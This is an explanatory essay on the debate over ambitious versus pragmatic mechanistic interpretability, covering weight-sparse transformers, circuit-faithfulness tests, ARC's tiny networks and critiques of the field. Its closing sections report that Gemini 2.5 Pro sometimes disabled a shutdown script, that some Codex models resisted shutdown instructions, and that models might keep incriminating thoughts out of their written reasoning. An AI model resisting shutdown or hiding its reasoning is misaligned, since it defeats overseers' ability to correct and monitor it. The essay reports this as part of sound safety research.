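In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), a researcher at OpenAI giving his personal view, defends the goal that the DeepMind team gave up. His first argument is an analogy with debugging. A programmer looking for a fault can print a few values and guess, or use a debugger to inspect what the program is doing at each step, which often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when several explanations fit a model's behaviour, for instance when it may be scheming.

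Gao's second argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which he expects to look very different from present models. Researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. If they know only that it seems to work, it could fail without warning.

Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that researchers need feedback, but he would measure the quality of the explanation itself. One test replaces a feature's real activations with those predicted from a written description of the feature, then checks whether the model still performs well. Another checks whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised, which leaves plenty of room for measurable progress.

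As evidence of progress, Gao compares the IOI circuit of 2022 with newer circuits from OpenAI. The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. The newer circuits use roughly half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviours that Gao considers about as complex. They also passed a slightly stricter test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text rather than over sentences written for the task.

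Gao acknowledges a large weakness in the comparison. Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, while the OpenAI team trained new models to be easy to explain. Gao thinks researchers could extend the OpenAI team's technique to existing models.

### Models with most of their weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

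"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" studied language models trained so that most of their weights were zero. It used 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well on each task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

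The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model produces the matching mark.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far, which gives

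$$\text{depth signal} \approx \frac{k\,v}{n}$$

where *k* is the number of opening brackets, *n* the number of tokens and *v* the signal from one bracket. A later head produces two closing brackets if the result is above a threshold. With 20 tokens, a single list gives 0.05*v* and a list inside a list gives 0.1*v*. But if the nested list grows to 80 tokens, its signal falls to 0.025*v*, below that of the short single list.

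Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict that the model would close a single list twice if an earlier comment contained an extra opening bracket, and would close a very long nested list only once. The full model made both mistakes. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score, because the researchers correctly predicted how the whole model would fail on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

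Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the most capable models ever to work this way. They have also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

To explain an ordinary model, the researchers trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to produce a single quote. A second example worked less well. The researchers suggest training such a pair on a narrow subject such as deception, which would take less effort than explaining everything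 a model does but would still require a good collection of deceptive and honest examples.

### Readable circuits that the model does not use

In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the work on small models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and these looked interpretable. But further tests suggested that the circuit search could find circuits that did not reflect how the full model worked.

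In the real task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Leo ran," and continues with "he" or "she". One test replaced these answers with nonsense ones, "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this rule from stories, but the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 parts. Arora and colleagues had used a similar test to show the same weakness in distributed alignment search (DAS).

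Another test used a simplified form of IOI, in which the model should complete "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". Every sentence in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could pick the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or reversing the second's. The full model was right on 81% of sentences whose names had the same gender, so it could not have relied only on the second name. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that met the required score, but many of those circuits got almost every same-gender sentence wrong.

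Components also changed roles between the full model and the circuit. One head attends mainly to the name in the full model, but in the circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because its other parts carried almost no signal from words other than names. Someone who correctly understood the circuit would therefore have been wrong about what this head does in the full model.

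These results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training. The replication also set ablated activations to zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages. The critic concedes that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 parts for the simple pronoun task. One proposed remedy is to ablate many different subsets of the components outside the circuit, chosen at random or to disrupt the circuit as much as possible, because a search that always ablates all of them can exploit effects that happen to cancel out.

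*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports sparse training more directly because it tests single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Sparse models may therefore be easier to understand, even though researchers cannot yet reliably extract their circuits.

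### What it takes to understand 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, thinks the ambitious side of interpretability has spent too little effort on simple models. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, released networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest one ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but did not succeed.

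ARC's standard is demanding. An explanation should let a researcher calculate how often the model is right by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. One 10-parameter network reads two numbers, *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub>, and should identify the smaller. The difference between its two output scores always has the form

$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

with positive coefficients that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the coefficients differ in a direction that cannot cause a mistake. In the other two they should be equal but match only to about one part in 2<sup>11</sup>, so the network errs when the inputs are almost the same. For random inputs, ARC calculates an error rate of

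$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

which is very close to the measured rate. Measuring it by experiment would take tens of thousands of examples.

The 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons approximately compute, and used this to design a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. But this did not explain the other 11 neurons or predict the trained network's accuracy. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still presented such accuracy estimates as a difficult research target.

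This kind of explanation could help with failures too rare to find by testing. If a model misbehaves once in a billion uses, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. However, a model with 8 billion parameters is about 19 million times as large as the network ARC could not fully explain. ARC's results can support doing more work on simple models, because researchers have not mastered them, or doing less, because full understanding seems far away.

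A reply to Gao's post supports the second reading. To be certain of an answer about a model, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, and a person cannot hold that much detail in mind. Self-repair and components that oppose the behaviour under study make even weaker assurances hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues had found both in GPT-2 small, so one contribution of their IOI study was to show why full understanding might be out of reach.

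### Whether toy problems should have paid off by now

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that toy problems are easier than real ones because they are a different kind of problem, not just because they are smaller. To explain a network that does modular addition, a person works out a short program that does the same thing. Casper compared this to program synthesis, which tries to make computers write programs automatically. Nobody would expect to advance that field by writing simple programs by hand. He also argued that after about six years, work on circuits should have begun to produce tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives.

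Defenders reply that toy problems have often led to theories that helped with real ones, in ways nobody could have predicted. Casper accepts this but doubts that it makes toy problems an especially good use of effort for safety. Marks and colleagues have since removed a gender bias from a classifier, using a method they first tried on subject-verb agreement. Casper had asked for this kind of result, though the model was very small and the problem was chosen to suit the method. AI agents have also begun to explain circuits, which weakens the objection that the work depends on human insight. But in the study by Khan and colleagues, the agent that did best on toy networks did worst on a real circuit.

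Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject the whole programme. They argue that language models are complex systems, like the weather, and that scientists do not predict the weather by tracking molecules. A large model takes up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out almost everything, including unusual cases that follow no simple rule and are often the dangerous ones.

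Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, and the components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns on such work "roughly nonexistent" and would spend less on it and more on representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to monitor or steer a model.

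The argument about length is strong against a complete explanation, but many safety questions don't require one. There could be a short answer to whether a model is using a hint it doesn't mention, even if there is no short explanation of the whole model. The argument about unusual cases is harder to dismiss, because agreement and IOI circuits also failed after small changes to a sentence. But it applies to representation engineering too. Probes for deception use patterns across many neurons, and some detected the instruction to lie instead of the lie. Researchers who prefer these methods still need the controls that others developed on simpler tasks.

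Part of their case gets support from steering against evaluation awareness, which Anthropic reported later in 2025 and which was useful without any circuit. But this result also shows that work on a model's internals can be useful, so their estimate of the returns looks too low if it covers more than circuits.

### Curiosity as a guide

In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the reasoning behind the pragmatic approach. He thinks asking how each project will make AI safer within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out the theories. Ngo considers mechanistic interpretability one of only two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good, because it aims at scientific understanding.

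Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that such improvements could greatly reduce the risk from AI. Ngo's examples are also all successes, and a fair comparison would include the many people who followed their curiosity for years without finding anything important. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it. It suggests that researchers explore freely for about two weeks and then look for a way to test what they found.

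The team's main example of pragmatic work, the steering experiment, fits Ngo's view surprisingly well. It began when Anthropic researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, who leads that group, told the DeepMind team that objective tasks are useful for checking a discovery but not particularly helpful in making it.

But Lindsey's group was exploring new and highly capable models that few others could study, so its success is better evidence for following curiosity than for studying simple tasks. A curious researcher will probably discover more in a recent model than in the IOI circuit, which many teams have already examined. ARC's small networks are an exception because they are simple but still largely unexplained.

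### Three disagreements of fact

Few people in this debate want research on simple tasks to stop. The DeepMind team calls full reverse-engineering one bet among several, and the critic who told Gao that full understanding was unattainable still wants people to pursue most of the research he described. They mainly disagree about what the next researcher should do, which depends on three estimates:

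$$\text{value} \approx P(\text{ready in time}) \times P(\text{still applies}) \times \text{gain over simpler methods}$$

The formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how modest disagreements multiply. Someone who is twice as optimistic about each of the three terms will value the same project eight times as highly.

The disagreement depends partly on how soon dangerous systems will arrive. The DeepMind team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility of AGI in two to five years. One of those years has passed. A supporter of Gao's position would judge research by what it could achieve with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. If AI can do most of the work, even a short period might be enough. But the DeepMind team would want frequent tests even if AGI were 20 years away, so timing doesn't settle the disagreement.

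Gao expects future dangerous systems to differ greatly from present models, while the DeepMind team expects the first ones to be fairly similar if they arrive soon. Both could be right about different periods. Large differences would make findings about today's models less useful, but they would not automatically favour studying simple tasks, because findings about GPT-2 small might become outdated too. Tigges and colleagues traced the IOI steps across model sizes, but only within a single model family. Nobody can yet test whether such an explanation would survive the changes Gao expects.

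The DeepMind team recommends trying prompts, probes and steering, and reading the model's written reasoning, before trying more complicated methods. In one case, it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When the researchers told the model that allowing shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations.

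Palisade, a research organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted when given the same instruction. The DeepMind team could not investigate because those models are closed. Simple methods may also become less reliable if models learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning. A deeper understanding of their internals could then be worth much more than it is today. Supporters of ambitious interpretability hope that this understanding would be harder for a model to evade than a single probe, but studies of simple tasks have not tested this.
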